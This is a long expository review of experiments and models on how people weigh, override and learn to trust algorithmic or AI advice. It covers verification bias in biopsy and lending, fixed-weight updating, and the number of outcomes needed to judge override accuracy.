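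Sieck and Arkes also asked some people, every 40 cases, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. In the test, these people looked at the equation in about 43% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest. Their probability estimates became somewhat more accurate, but their share of correct answers hardly changed. The question may have worked by getting people used to looking at the equation during practice, rather than by teaching them about their own record.

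In a third experiment, with 75 undergraduates, Sieck and Arkes made the charts harder to ignore. Half of the participants saw a chart of how accurate and how confident they had been over 60 practice cases. They then had to recall both figures, say whether they were overconfident, and work out how much they should change their confidence. They could look at the chart again, but could not go on until their answers were correct. Nobody saw the outcomes of individual cases, and the equation was available only in the test.

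| In the test | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% of cases | 68% of cases |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 68% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 6 points |

The clearest improvement in the three experiments came from a performance summary that people had to work through. Participants who did this exercise scored higher because they disagreed with the equation less often, not because they got better at choosing when to disagree. The reported averages imply that participants were right in about 25% of their disagreements without the exercise and about 20% with it. They would have scored about 75% if they had followed the equation every time.

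Seeing more outcomes doesn't seem to be enough on its own. People changed how they used advice after 10 or 15 outcomes in the experiments by Ahn and Dietvorst, but 120 outcomes had no clear effect on the undergraduates in the juror task. Those undergraduates often hadn't looked at the equation, and without knowing what it predicted, they couldn't use the outcome to judge its accuracy.

The timing of the test may also explain some of the difference. Sieck and Arkes measured performance after feedback had stopped, as Dietvorst and colleagues did in their 2015 studies, while Ahn and colleagues measured it as feedback continued. Their participants may have been reacting to the last few couples rather than learning something that would last. To check, the researchers would have needed participants to judge another set of couples without seeing the outcomes.

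None of these experiments tested feedback on experienced professionals working in their own field. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online. The baseball experts who ignored the rule suggest that professionals could be harder to persuade. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1996 study by Whitecotton in which professional financial analysts who were more confident in their own forecasts relied less on a decision aid. But experts might also benefit more than students from seeing outcomes, because they may know something the algorithm doesn't and could learn when that knowledge helps.

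### The same weight for every case

To use private information well, a person has to give advice more weight in some cases than in others. But Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe a bias toward giving an algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not the person has private information.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found something similar in an experiment on how people change their beliefs after advice. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is here the process that produces the AI's recommendations.) They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer.

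How much a participant should change her estimate depends on where it started. Suppose the AI outputs "over 21" three times as often for people who are over 21 as for people who are not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a participant who starts at 50% and sees "over 21" should raise her estimate by 25 points, to 75%. If she starts at 5%, she should raise it by only about 9 points, to about 14%, because she already had strong evidence that the person was younger.

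Participants did roughly the opposite. They moved furthest when the AI contradicted a view they were sure about, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong view. Much of this pattern would appear if people always moved a fixed fraction of the way toward the AI's answer. Suppose a participant takes "more likely over 21" to mean 75%, and always moves a fifth of the way there. She moves 14 points if she starts at 5%, but only 5 points if she starts at 50%. Kovach and colleagues found that a rule of this kind predicted people's answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Another rule, under which people don't move if they already agree with the AI, also predicted better than the Bayesian one.

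In the experiment, about half of the participants learned how the AI had been trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21, while the rest learned none of this. Both groups changed their judgments more when the AI contradicted a strong view than when they had been unsure, so knowing the AI's average accuracy did not remove this difference.

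Feedback on averages would have trouble correcting a fixed weight even if people paid close attention to it. Take an invented example of a buyer who forecasts weekly sales for a shop. In ordinary weeks, the algorithm is more accurate than she is. In the other half of weeks, she knows about something that the algorithm doesn't, such as a street festival or a rival's closing sale, and she is more accurate. Her errors and the algorithm's are unrelated. The table gives the typical size of the error, in units sold:

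| Forecast | Ordinary weeks | Weeks with private information | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 20 | 10 | 15.8 |
| Algorithm alone | 10 | 20 | 15.8 |
| Weight of advice always 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Weight of advice 0.8 in ordinary weeks, 0.2 in the others | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

(Typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which is why the figures for all weeks are not simple averages.)

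Suppose the buyer gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 every week. At the end of the year, she receives a summary showing that she and the algorithm were equally accurate. She reasonably concludes that both should get equal weight, as they already do. The summary may also show that her final forecasts had a typical error of 11.2, well below the 15.8 that she or the algorithm would have had alone. This looks like a success, and she can't learn from the summary that she could reduce the error to 8.9.

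A weight of 0.5 is the best single weight, so a better estimate of either average wouldn't help her. She needs to know how the two forecasts compare, separately for weeks when she has private information and weeks when she doesn't. She could work this out from weekly outcomes if she had written down, before each result came in, whether she knew something the algorithm didn't.

The charts in the second juror experiment came closest to this kind of breakdown, because they separated cases where people had agreed with the equation from cases where they had disagreed. The charts had no detectable effect, but the participants had no private information. Because the buyer does have some, a breakdown could show her in which weeks to use her own judgment.

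## What can be learned when outcomes are seen only after some decisions?

In the experiments on algorithmic advice, participants who received outcome feedback saw how each case turned out whatever they had decided. A bail judge sees this only for the defendants she releases. This is *selective observation*, also called the selective labels problem, and it affects many decisions in which people receive algorithmic advice:

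| Setting | Outcome seen after | Outcome hidden after | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Release | Detention | Whether the defendant would have come to court |
| Biopsy | Taking a tissue sample | Sending the patient home | Whether the patient has cancer, unless it shows later |
| Lending | Granting the loan | Refusing it | Whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Hiring | Hiring the applicant | Rejecting the applicant | How well the applicant would have worked |

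In all four settings, people see only the mistakes they make by acting. A lender sees every default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

The same is true of overrides. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain will see whether that was a mistake, but she won't find out if she detains someone against a recommendation to release. The override rates in the mid-Atlantic city imply that more than half of the overrides there were detentions, so even a judge who kept perfect records could not have checked most of them.

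### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, worked out what selective observation does to someone who is trying to learn whether an algorithm is better than she is. Their main example is a doctor who decides whether to perform biopsies. The model goes through the same steps for each patient:

1. The patient either has cancer or doesn't. The share of patients who have it is the *base rate*.
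2. The doctor and the algorithm each judge whether the patient has cancer. The doctor knows how accurate she is. She also knows that the algorithm is one of two types, one better than her and one worse, but not which.
3. She estimates the patient's risk from both judgments, giving the algorithm's more influence the more strongly she believes that it is the better type. If the risk reaches a threshold, she performs a biopsy.
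4. If she performs the biopsy, she learns whether the algorithm was right and updates her belief about it by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't, her belief stays the same.

De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last step *verification bias*, a term from research on medical tests, where doctors often check a test's result only in patients who tested positive. The doctor also never performs a biopsy just to test the algorithm, because the stakes are high and she does what seems best for her current patient.

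In a hypothetical example, 20% of patients have cancer, and the doctor performs a biopsy if the risk is at least 20%. She is right about 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without it. The algorithm is right about 90% of each group if it is the better type and 70% if it is the worse type.

If she thinks that the two types are equally likely, she expects the algorithm to be right 80% of the time, just like her. When her belief that it is the better type is above 50%, she therefore follows the algorithm whenever they disagree. When her belief is below 50%, she follows her own view. (De Véricourt and Gurkan's formulas give two switching points, one for each way of disagreeing, and with these numbers both are 50%.)

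Each biopsy changes the odds she gives to the better type. The better type is right 90% of the time and the worse type 70%, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, which cuts them to a third. If she starts at 60%, one correct answer raises her belief to 66%, but one wrong answer lowers it to 33%. It takes about 4.4 correct answers to make up for one wrong one.

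### Why her doubt about a better algorithm never ends

Suppose the algorithm really is the better type. What the doctor sees depends on whom she is following:

| Per 100 patients | She follows the algorithm | She follows her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 26 | 32 |
| Algorithm turns out right | 18 | 28.8 |
| Algorithm turns out wrong | 8 | 3.2 |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 2.25 | 9 |
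| Her belief that it is better | Tends to fall | Tends to rise |

When she follows the algorithm, she biopsies only the patients it flags, so she sees all 8 of its false alarms but none of the 72 healthy patients it correctly cleared. She sees 2.25 right answers per wrong one, below the 4.4 she needs, so her belief falls until she stops following the algorithm. When she follows her own view, she biopsies some patients the algorithm would have sent home and usually finds that it was right about them. Her belief then rises until she starts following it again.

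De Véricourt and Gurkan track this with the *log-odds* of her belief, which is the logarithm of belief/(1 − belief). It is 0 at a belief of 50%, and each new piece of evidence simply adds to it or subtracts from it. For someone who always follows the algorithm, the average change per patient is:

drift = base rate × hit rate × ln(0.9/0.7) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × ln(0.1/0.3)

The hit rate is the share of patients with cancer whom the algorithm flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. For the better type, the drift is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 1.099, or about −0.043. When she follows her own view, the drift is about +0.037, so her belief drifts back toward 50% from both sides.

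For someone who follows the better algorithm, the drift is zero at a base rate of about 33%, where there are 4.4 hits for every false alarm. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that above this base rate she eventually becomes sure that the algorithm is better, and that at or below it her belief wavers forever. The base rate in this example is 20%, so she never stops doubting.

This doubt makes her decisions worse. In the long run, her gains and losses of confidence must balance, which happens when she follows the algorithm for about 47% of patients. She then makes the right decision for about 85% of patients, compared with 90% if she always followed it. More experience doesn't help, because she learns no more from her 100,000th patient than from her 100th.

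Her override accuracy is only 31%, but someone watching her might think she has a talent for spotting the algorithm's mistakes, because she follows it for long stretches and overrides it in others. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, presented the research as evidence that people can keep overriding a better algorithm without any inherent mistrust of machines. The model shows that this could happen, but not how much of the overriding in real hospitals or courts happens this way.

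### How a worse algorithm can win a lender's trust

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the algorithm is the worse type, the person may become convinced that it is better if the base rate is above a second limit, but always ends up rejecting it otherwise. With algorithms that are right 90% or 70% of the time, this limit is about 65%.

The doctor isn't at risk of this. Her threshold is 20% and the base rate is 65%, so she would perform a biopsy whenever she or the algorithm suspected cancer, regardless of what she believed about the algorithm. At that threshold, her decision would depend on that belief in every disagreement only if the base rate were between about 13% and 30%.

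Lending fits better, because most borrowers repay and lenders want to be fairly sure of repayment. Suppose 70% of applicants would repay, and a lender grants a loan if the chance of repayment is at least 70%. As before, she is right 80% of the time, and the algorithm is the worse type, which is right 70% of the time.

If she follows the algorithm, she makes 58 loans per 100 applicants, and 49 are repaid. That is 5.4 right answers per wrong one, above the 4.4 she needs, so her confidence in the algorithm grows. If she follows her own view, she makes 62 loans and finds that the algorithm was right on 43.4 of these applicants and wrong on 18.6. That ratio is only 2.3, so her confidence in the algorithm falls.

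Her belief therefore moves away from 50%, and where it ends up can depend on early luck. A lender who starts out trusting the algorithm and sees a run of repaid loans may follow it permanently. She sees 84% of her borrowers repay and has little reason to worry, but 90% would repay if she chose borrowers herself.

### When people mistrust the algorithm

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider people who give the algorithm's mistakes too much weight, as participants seemed to do in *Algorithm Aversion*. Suppose the doctor in the biopsy example gives each of the algorithm's errors slightly more than twice the weight it deserves. When she follows her own view, she still sees 9 right answers for every wrong one, but that is no longer enough to restore her confidence in the algorithm. She stops wavering and becomes certain that the algorithm is worse than her own judgment, although it is better.

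The same bias could protect the lender. If she gave the algorithm's errors about 25% more weight than they deserved, 5.4 right answers per wrong one would no longer raise her confidence, and she would always end up rejecting the worse algorithm. Mistrust can therefore prevent one learning failure and cause another, and the person can't tell from her own cases which failure she faces.

De Véricourt and Gurkan model another form of mistrust, in which the person gives her own judgment a fixed amount of extra weight when she decides. If the extra weight is moderate, it changes how sure she must be before she follows the algorithm, but it does not change the base-rate limits.

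### When she should combine both judgments

So far, the doctor's best strategy has been to follow either her own judgment or the algorithm's, whichever is more accurate. De Véricourt and Gurkan also study a case in which she should combine the two judgments but doesn't know how. If the algorithm flags patients freely, she should perform a biopsy only when she and the algorithm both suspect cancer. If it flags them sparingly, she should perform one when either suspects cancer.

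If she becomes fairly sure that the algorithm flags freely, she will biopsy only patients whom they both suspect. An algorithm that flags freely is more likely to flag any given patient, with or without cancer, so every biopsy is evidence for what she already believes, whatever the result. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, below a certain base rate, she always ends up with this belief, even if the algorithm flags sparingly. She then sends home patients whom only one of them suspected and never learns which of those patients had cancer.

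A person who has information the algorithm lacks should combine her judgment with the algorithm's. If she sees outcomes only after some decisions, she could settle on a poor way of combining the two and see no evidence that she should change it.

### What the doctor could learn from patients she sends home

The failures depend on the strong assumption that the doctor learns nothing from patients without a biopsy. She doesn't know whether those patients have cancer, but she knows what the algorithm predicted for them. In the biopsy example, the better type of algorithm flags 26 of 100 patients and the worse type flags 38. After a few hundred patients, she could get a good idea of which type she has just by counting flags.

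In an appendix, De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who updates her belief correctly after every patient, including those she sends home without a biopsy, always learns which type of algorithm she has. With the numbers in the example, she would eventually stop doubting the better algorithm even if she gave the patients without a biopsy only about a third of the weight that correct updating requires.

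The doctor in the example could also learn from biopsies alone if she interpreted them differently. If she follows the better type of algorithm, 18 of 26 biopsies (69%) find cancer, compared with 14 of 38 (37%) for the worse type. By comparing her own rate with these two figures, she would soon know which type she had. In the model, she goes wrong because she judges each biopsy as if the algorithm had played no part in choosing the patient. She counts false alarms against it without accounting for the fact that, by following it, she biopsies only the patients it flags.

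The learning failure is therefore partly a reasoning error, which a good performance summary might correct. But both methods require knowing how accurate each type of algorithm would be and what the base rate is, and a real doctor may not know these things. Suppose she thinks that 20% of her patients have cancer, but the true figure is 35%. The better type would then flag 38 patients out of 100, the number she would expect from the worse type. She can't easily check the base rate, because she performs biopsies mainly on the patients who seem most likely to have cancer.

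The most direct solution is to find out the outcomes of some of the patients she would otherwise send home. De Véricourt and Gurkan confirm that she would always learn the algorithm's type if she saw every patient's outcome. A later section discusses checking a random sample instead. Statistical methods can also estimate some of the missing outcomes, but only with further assumptions.

### How people fill in outcomes they never see

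Unlike the doctor in the model, real people don't seem to ignore cases without feedback. In *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007), people learned a simple decision task with selective feedback and performed no worse for it. The paper concludes that people reconstruct their experience using what they know about the task in general, rather than just recording the outcomes they see.

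*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) tested this idea in three further experiments. Whether people received feedback depended on their decision in some conditions, as in lending and hiring, and on the outcome itself in others. The researchers used a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to the cases they remember, and compared assumptions about what people store when they see no outcome. The results supported the idea that people store the outcome they think most likely, as if it had happened.

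An experiment that gave some people feedback only after positive decisions, as in hiring, also found little lasting harm. People who saw every outcome performed best, but the difference was small after 300 practice cases. Those with partial feedback generally made fewer positive decisions, except when only 20% of cases were positive.

Filling in outcomes would help the doctor in the biopsy example. When she follows the better algorithm, it clears 74 patients out of 100. If she assumes that all 74 are healthy, she will be wrong about only 2. Adding the biopsies, she counts 92 right answers and 8 wrong, or 11.5 to 1, and her belief correctly rises. If she followed the worse type, she would count 76 right and 24 wrong, or about 3.2 to 1, and her belief would correctly fall. With these numbers, she would learn the truth about either type, even in periods when she followed her own view.

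This works because nearly all the patients she sends home are healthy. It works much less well when the person's guesses are often wrong, as they could easily be when she overrides good advice. In an invented example, a judge detains 40 people against recommendations to release them because she expects them all to miss court, but 30 of them would have come. If she remembers all 40 as people who would have missed court, she will think her overrides were 100% accurate, when the true figure is 25%.

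Her filled-in outcomes come from the same judgment that led her to override the algorithm, so they can't show her that that judgment was wrong. They may even make her more confident, because she remembers a failure where she might have estimated only a 60% risk. The experiments don't show how common this is, because they tested how well people learned a task, not how well they learned when to override an algorithm.

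### Can selective observation explain lasting misjudgement of AI?

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use verification bias to help explain why people might keep misjudging AI systems even after long experience with them. They conclude that a more capable AI may not make the people who work with it more productive if they overestimate it.

In their model, a worker sets up a project, an AI attempts it, and the worker spends some time reviewing the result and correcting it if necessary. More review makes each project more likely to succeed, but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who overestimates the AI spends too little time on review.

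The table shows an invented case based on their formulas. Setting up a project takes one hour, and an hour of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures. The worker knows how large the AI is but may be wrong about how much size improves its work. In the third column she thinks size helps twice as much as it does, and in the last column she thinks it helps half as much.

| AI's success rate without review | Successful projects per 100 hours: accurate view of the AI | Overestimates the AI | Underestimates the AI |
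|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 29% | 38.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| 39% | 42.4 | 39.3 | 40.6 |

A worker who judges the AI accurately does better with each improvement in it. When the AI succeeds 29% of the time, a worker who overestimates it thinks it succeeds 50% of the time and stops reviewing its work. She then completes fewer successful projects than she would with an AI that contributed nothing. Underestimating the AI is much less harmful in this range.

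The result depends on workers continuing to misjudge the AI. Qi and Wang give several reasons why they might. AI systems handle very different tasks, so people may learn little from one task about another, and new versions may arrive faster than people can learn about the old ones. People may also believe that their own case is too unusual for an algorithm to understand. Qi and Wang also point to verification bias, citing de Véricourt and Gurkan's result that someone can hesitate forever.

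Qi and Wang describe de Véricourt and Gurkan's result slightly wrongly when they write that people typically see whether an AI was correct only when they follow its advice. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the doctor sees the outcome whenever she performs a biopsy, including when she overrides the algorithm to do so. The difference matters because those overrides are how she regains confidence in a better algorithm.

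The doctor who hesitates forever trusts a better algorithm too little, whereas the worker in the scaling paradox trusts the AI too much. Lasting overconfidence appears in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model only when the algorithm is worse than the person and the base rate is high.

The worker in Qi and Wang's model also doesn't face selective observation in any obvious way. She is paid for each project that succeeds, so she should be able to tell how many do. In the worst row of the table, she does no review and expects half of her projects to succeed, but only 29% do. She would probably notice this within a few dozen projects. Her overconfidence would be much more likely to last if mistakes stayed hidden, for example if nobody checked the legal citations in a brief or the advice a customer received. Qi and Wang assume a fixed misjudgement and work out its effects, so their model doesn't test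 whether the misjudgement would survive feedback.

They also consider whether firms should correct workers' beliefs about the AI. Correction helps most when workers overestimate the AI, because they then start reviewing its work properly. When workers underestimate it, correction raises their output but may not raise the firm's profit. The firm, not the worker, pays for the AI on every project, so the firm may prefer workers to take on fewer projects and review each one more carefully.

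## How many outcomes does it take to tell good overrides from bad ones?

If a judge overrides an algorithm 100 times a year and is right in 45% of those overrides, it will take nearly eight years of outcomes to show that she does worse than chance. This assumes she learns how every case would have turned out, including those of people she detained.

Useful outcomes are scarce even then, because we can only learn whether the judge or the algorithm is better from cases where they disagree. When they make the same yes-or-no decision, both are right or both are wrong. At the 18% override rate in the mid-Atlantic city, a judge would have to decide about 560 cases to make 100 overrides.

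### How accurate overrides have to be

When a person overrides a yes-or-no recommendation, either the person or the algorithm is right. If the two possible errors are equally bad, overriding improves decisions only when more than half of the overrides are right. A judge who is right in 45 of 100 overrides makes 55 errors where the algorithm would have made 45, so her overrides add 10 errors.

Unequal costs move this line:

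break-even accuracy = cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + cost of wrongly following the algorithm)

The doctor in the earlier example performs a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 20%. This threshold makes sense if missing a cancer is four times as harmful as doing an unnecessary biopsy. When she orders a biopsy against the algorithm's advice, she needs to be right only more than 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the time. When she sends home a patient the algorithm has flagged, she needs to be right more than 80% of the time. If she is right in half of her overrides in each direction, her extra biopsies help patients on balance and her cancelled biopsies harm them, but her overall override accuracy of 50% doesn't show this.

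People don't necessarily change their predictions when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether police would re-arrest defendants within three years. One group earned $0.36 for correctly predicting a re-arrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none, so they would earn more on average by predicting a re-arrest whenever its chance was above one third. A second group had these rewards reversed, and a third had equal rewards. Before seeing the algorithm's advice, all three groups predicted a re-arrest in 57% to 59% of cases, although 90% of participants could state their rewards correctly. The sums were small, and a doctor may well respond more when a patient's life is at stake.

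### How long one person's record takes

With equal costs, the number of overrides needed to tell a true accuracy of *p* from 50% is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 is for a 5% two-sided test, which would wrongly single out one in 20 people whose true accuracy is 50%. The 0.84 is for 80% power, so the test would detect a person with accuracy *p* four times out of five. For an accuracy of 45%, the formula gives (0.980 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 overrides.

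| True override accuracy | Overrides needed | Time at 100 a year | Errors added by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4,900 | 49 years | 196 |
| 45% | 780 | 7.8 years | 78 |
| 40% | 194 | 1.9 years | 39 |
| 30% | 47 | 6 months | 19 |

Halving the distance between the share of overrides that are right and 50% roughly quadruples the number of overrides needed. Very poor overriding therefore takes few overrides to detect. The undergraduates in the juror experiment were right in about 25% of their disagreements with the equation, and about 30 disagreements would have been enough to show this if someone had counted. Slightly poor overriding does less harm each year but more harm in total before anyone can detect it. The required numbers are the same above 50%, so a court would also need about 780 overrides to establish that a judge is right in 55% of them.

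One year of outcomes leaves a lot of doubt about how accurate a judge's overrides are. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, used about 100 people's answers to estimate how often people judge a given case correctly, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same margin applies to a year with 100 overrides. A judge who was right in 45 of them could have a true accuracy between about 35% and 55%. A judge whose true accuracy is 45% would still be right in at least half of her overrides in nearly one year out of five.

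Comparing two people takes even longer, since luck affects both records. A court would need about 1,560 overrides from each judge to tell one with 45% accuracy from one with 50%.

A 5% significance test is a sensible standard for deciding whether to take away a judge's discretion, but she doesn't need that much certainty to change her own habits. Being right in 45 of 100 overrides is weak evidence that she should override less, and she can act on it while she collects more.

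### Splitting the record by type of case

To learn which types of case warrant an override, a judge has to split her record by type, which leaves fewer outcomes for each. Suppose her 100 overrides a year fall evenly into five types. Telling 40% from 50% within one type still takes 194 overrides, or nearly ten years at 20 a year. Telling 45% from 50% takes 39 years.

Testing five types separately also makes a misleading result more likely. If her true accuracy is 50% in all of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significantly better or worse. She could guard against this by using a 1% test for each type, but she would then need about 290 overrides per type, or more than 14 years, to tell 40% accuracy from 50%.

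Splitting overrides by type can save time if the difference between the types is large. In the example of 200 bail cases, the judge was right in 20 of 30 disagreements where she had private information and in 5 of 30 where she didn't. If those are her true rates and she overrides in all such cases, her overall accuracy is 42%, which would take about 280 overrides to tell from 50%. If she tested each type separately, she would need about 70 overrides with private information and fewer than 20 without it. But she has to choose the split before she looks at the outcomes, because someone who tries enough splits will find a large difference by chance.

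### Using other people's records

Small records tend to exaggerate how good or bad people are. Someone who is right in 12 of 20 overrides has a record of 60%, but a person with a true accuracy of 50% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Statisticians deal with this by *shrinkage*, which means moving an individual's figure toward the average of a comparable group:

estimate = (correct overrides + prior weight × group average) / (overrides + prior weight)

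Suppose the group average is 50% and the prior is worth 40 cases. The person starts as if she had already made 40 overrides and been right in 20. If she then gets 12 of her own 20 overrides right, her estimate is (12 + 20) / (20 + 40), or 53%. Her own record counts for more as it grows. With 120 correct overrides out of 200, the estimate would be 58%.

The right prior weight depends on how much true accuracy varies within the group. A weight of 40 suits a group whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If they vary more than that, the weight should be smaller.

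The choice of group can change the conclusion. If her colleagues were right in only 40% of their overrides, the same 12 out of 20 would give an estimate of 47%, and the best guess would be that her overrides do slight harm. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate for the group as a whole, but it can be unfair to an unusual member. A specialist who is good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes will look mediocre for a long time if her hospital compares her with generalists.

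### When bad outcomes are rare

When bad outcomes are rare, a person sees long runs without an error and then one vivid failure. In an invented example, a judge releases 100 people a year against recommendations to detain them, and police later arrest 2% of them for a violent crime. She has a 36% chance of seeing no such arrest in her next 50 releases and a 13% chance of seeing none all year. A year without an arrest would not show that her releases were safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% would take about 980 releases, or nearly ten years, even though the higher rate means twice as many violent crimes.

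If the judge was unsure whether her true rate was 1% or 2%, one arrest should double the odds she gives to 2%. About 70 releases without an arrest should bring the odds back to where they were. She may find it hard to give those releases enough weight when newspapers report the arrest and nobody mentions the 70 people who were not arrested.

Harmful overrides can also look excellent when the outcome being predicted is rare. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a breast-cancer screening test that flags 80% of women with cancer and clears 90% of women without it. If 1% of women have cancer, then in every 1,000 women the test flags 8 of the 10 with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it. Only about 7% of flagged women have cancer, so a doctor who dismissed every flag would be right about 93% of the time, with 12 correct overrides for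 every cancer she missed. But if missing a cancer does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up, she would need to be right more than 98% of the time for her overrides to do more good than harm.

Many people, including physicians, instead assume that a flagged woman has about an 80% chance of cancer. This is *base-rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how common something is.

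Von Felten and colleagues tested how base-rate neglect combines with advice from an AI trained on data that misrepresents how common each disease is. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe. They used two AI tools, each for 60 patients. For each patient, they answered, saw the tool's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, which is called *class imbalance*. They chose the patients so that each tool's advice was right exactly half the time.

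| When participants and the AI disagreed | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy tool, participants rejected more bad advice but also nearly all of the good advice. Even so, they chose dengue more often after seeing the tool's advice. Over time, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing any advice on that patient. With the balanced tool, participants chose dengue less often over time.

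Von Felten and colleagues interpret the low switching rate as under-reliance by people who had noticed the tool's bias. Switching rarely could also have been sensible, because participants had read that dengue was very rare, and much of the advice they rejected was to diagnose dengue. The patients with the balanced tool were split equally among the three diseases, so even in that condition dengue was far more common than participants had been told.

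Participants apparently saw no outcomes, so the drift toward dengue came from repeated exposure to the advice. Seeing these patients' outcomes might have strengthened the drift, because participants would have learned that dengue was common. A hospital that reviews only its most serious cases with staff could create the same problem.

### Judging an algorithm by how often it agrees

People who never learn the outcomes of their cases can still see whether the algorithm agreed with them on each one. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people use this agreement as a substitute for outcome feedback. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted the results of 30 speed dates with help from one of three models, and never learned whether they or the model had been right. People in a pilot study had felt confident about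 the first 20 dates. Each model was right about 14 of these, but one agreed with most people's answers on all 20, another on 14 and the third on 8. The models made identical predictions on the last 10 dates.

People were more likely to follow a model on the last 10 dates if it had agreed with them more on the first 20. When their first answer differed from the model's, people whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

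The design shows how badly this shortcut can mislead people:

| On the first 20 dates | Most agreeable model | Least agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 14 | 14 |
| Most people were right | 14 | 14 |
| Model corrected most people's error | 0 | 6 |
| Model contradicted most people's correct answer | 0 | 6 |

The most agreeable model made the same mistakes as most people, so following it could not have improved their answers. The least agreeable model was right about every date that most people got wrong, so a person who knew when to follow it could have answered all 20 correctly.

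Agreement is a reasonable guide to an algorithm's accuracy if a person is usually right when she feels confident and her errors are unrelated to the algorithm's. Suppose she is right in 90% of such cases. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time will agree with her in 74% of them, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree in 58%, so she can tell which is better. If she is right in only 70% of her confident cases, the better algorithm will agree with her just 62% of the time, and she will underrate it if she takes her own answers as correct. If she is right half the time, an algorithm will agree with her half the time however accurate it is. Even a fair estimate from cases she finds easy may be a poor guide to the algorithm's accuracy in difficult ones.

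People seem to stop judging a model by how often it agrees with them once they are given a single figure for its accuracy. In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 dates that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Those told 80% relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with people earlier no longer had a clear effect on their reliance.

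Later tests had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues also varied how often the algorithm agreed with people, but used cases that people found difficult. Among participants who saw no outcomes, those with moderate agreement relied on the algorithm slightly more than those with little agreement, but high agreement did not increase reliance further. More agreement did make them more confident in their own predictions. Among participants who saw outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on reliance or confidence. The researchers had told all participants that the algorithm's percentages were well calibrated, which may have reduced the effect of agreement.

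Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that something like the shortcut could persist despite outcome feedback. In experiments with 901 people, they compared decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. After 25 cases with feedback on their own answers and the aid's, people still thought that aids with human-like errors were more accurate, and they were more likely to take such an aid's advice when it contradicted their own answer. Feedback may have worked better in Lu and Yin's experiment because participants were given the total number of the aid's successes, whereas here they had to keep count themselves.

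Experts can also mistake an AI's agreement for confirmation that they are right. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken one, the expert's final answer tended to be closer to the AI's, and her confidence tended to rise. The closeness is weak evidence that the AI influenced her answer, since an expert who repeated her first estimate would also end up near an AI that shared her error. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a confident expert has less reason to check.

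Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn about an AI adviser when they can't judge its accuracy by how often it agrees with them. In one experiment, participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser that argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. In both cases, it agreed with the participant's first answer on two of the four. On the fifth question, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in.

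| Followed the adviser on the fifth question | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Saw outcomes | 67% | 21% |
| Saw no outcomes | 38% | 48% |

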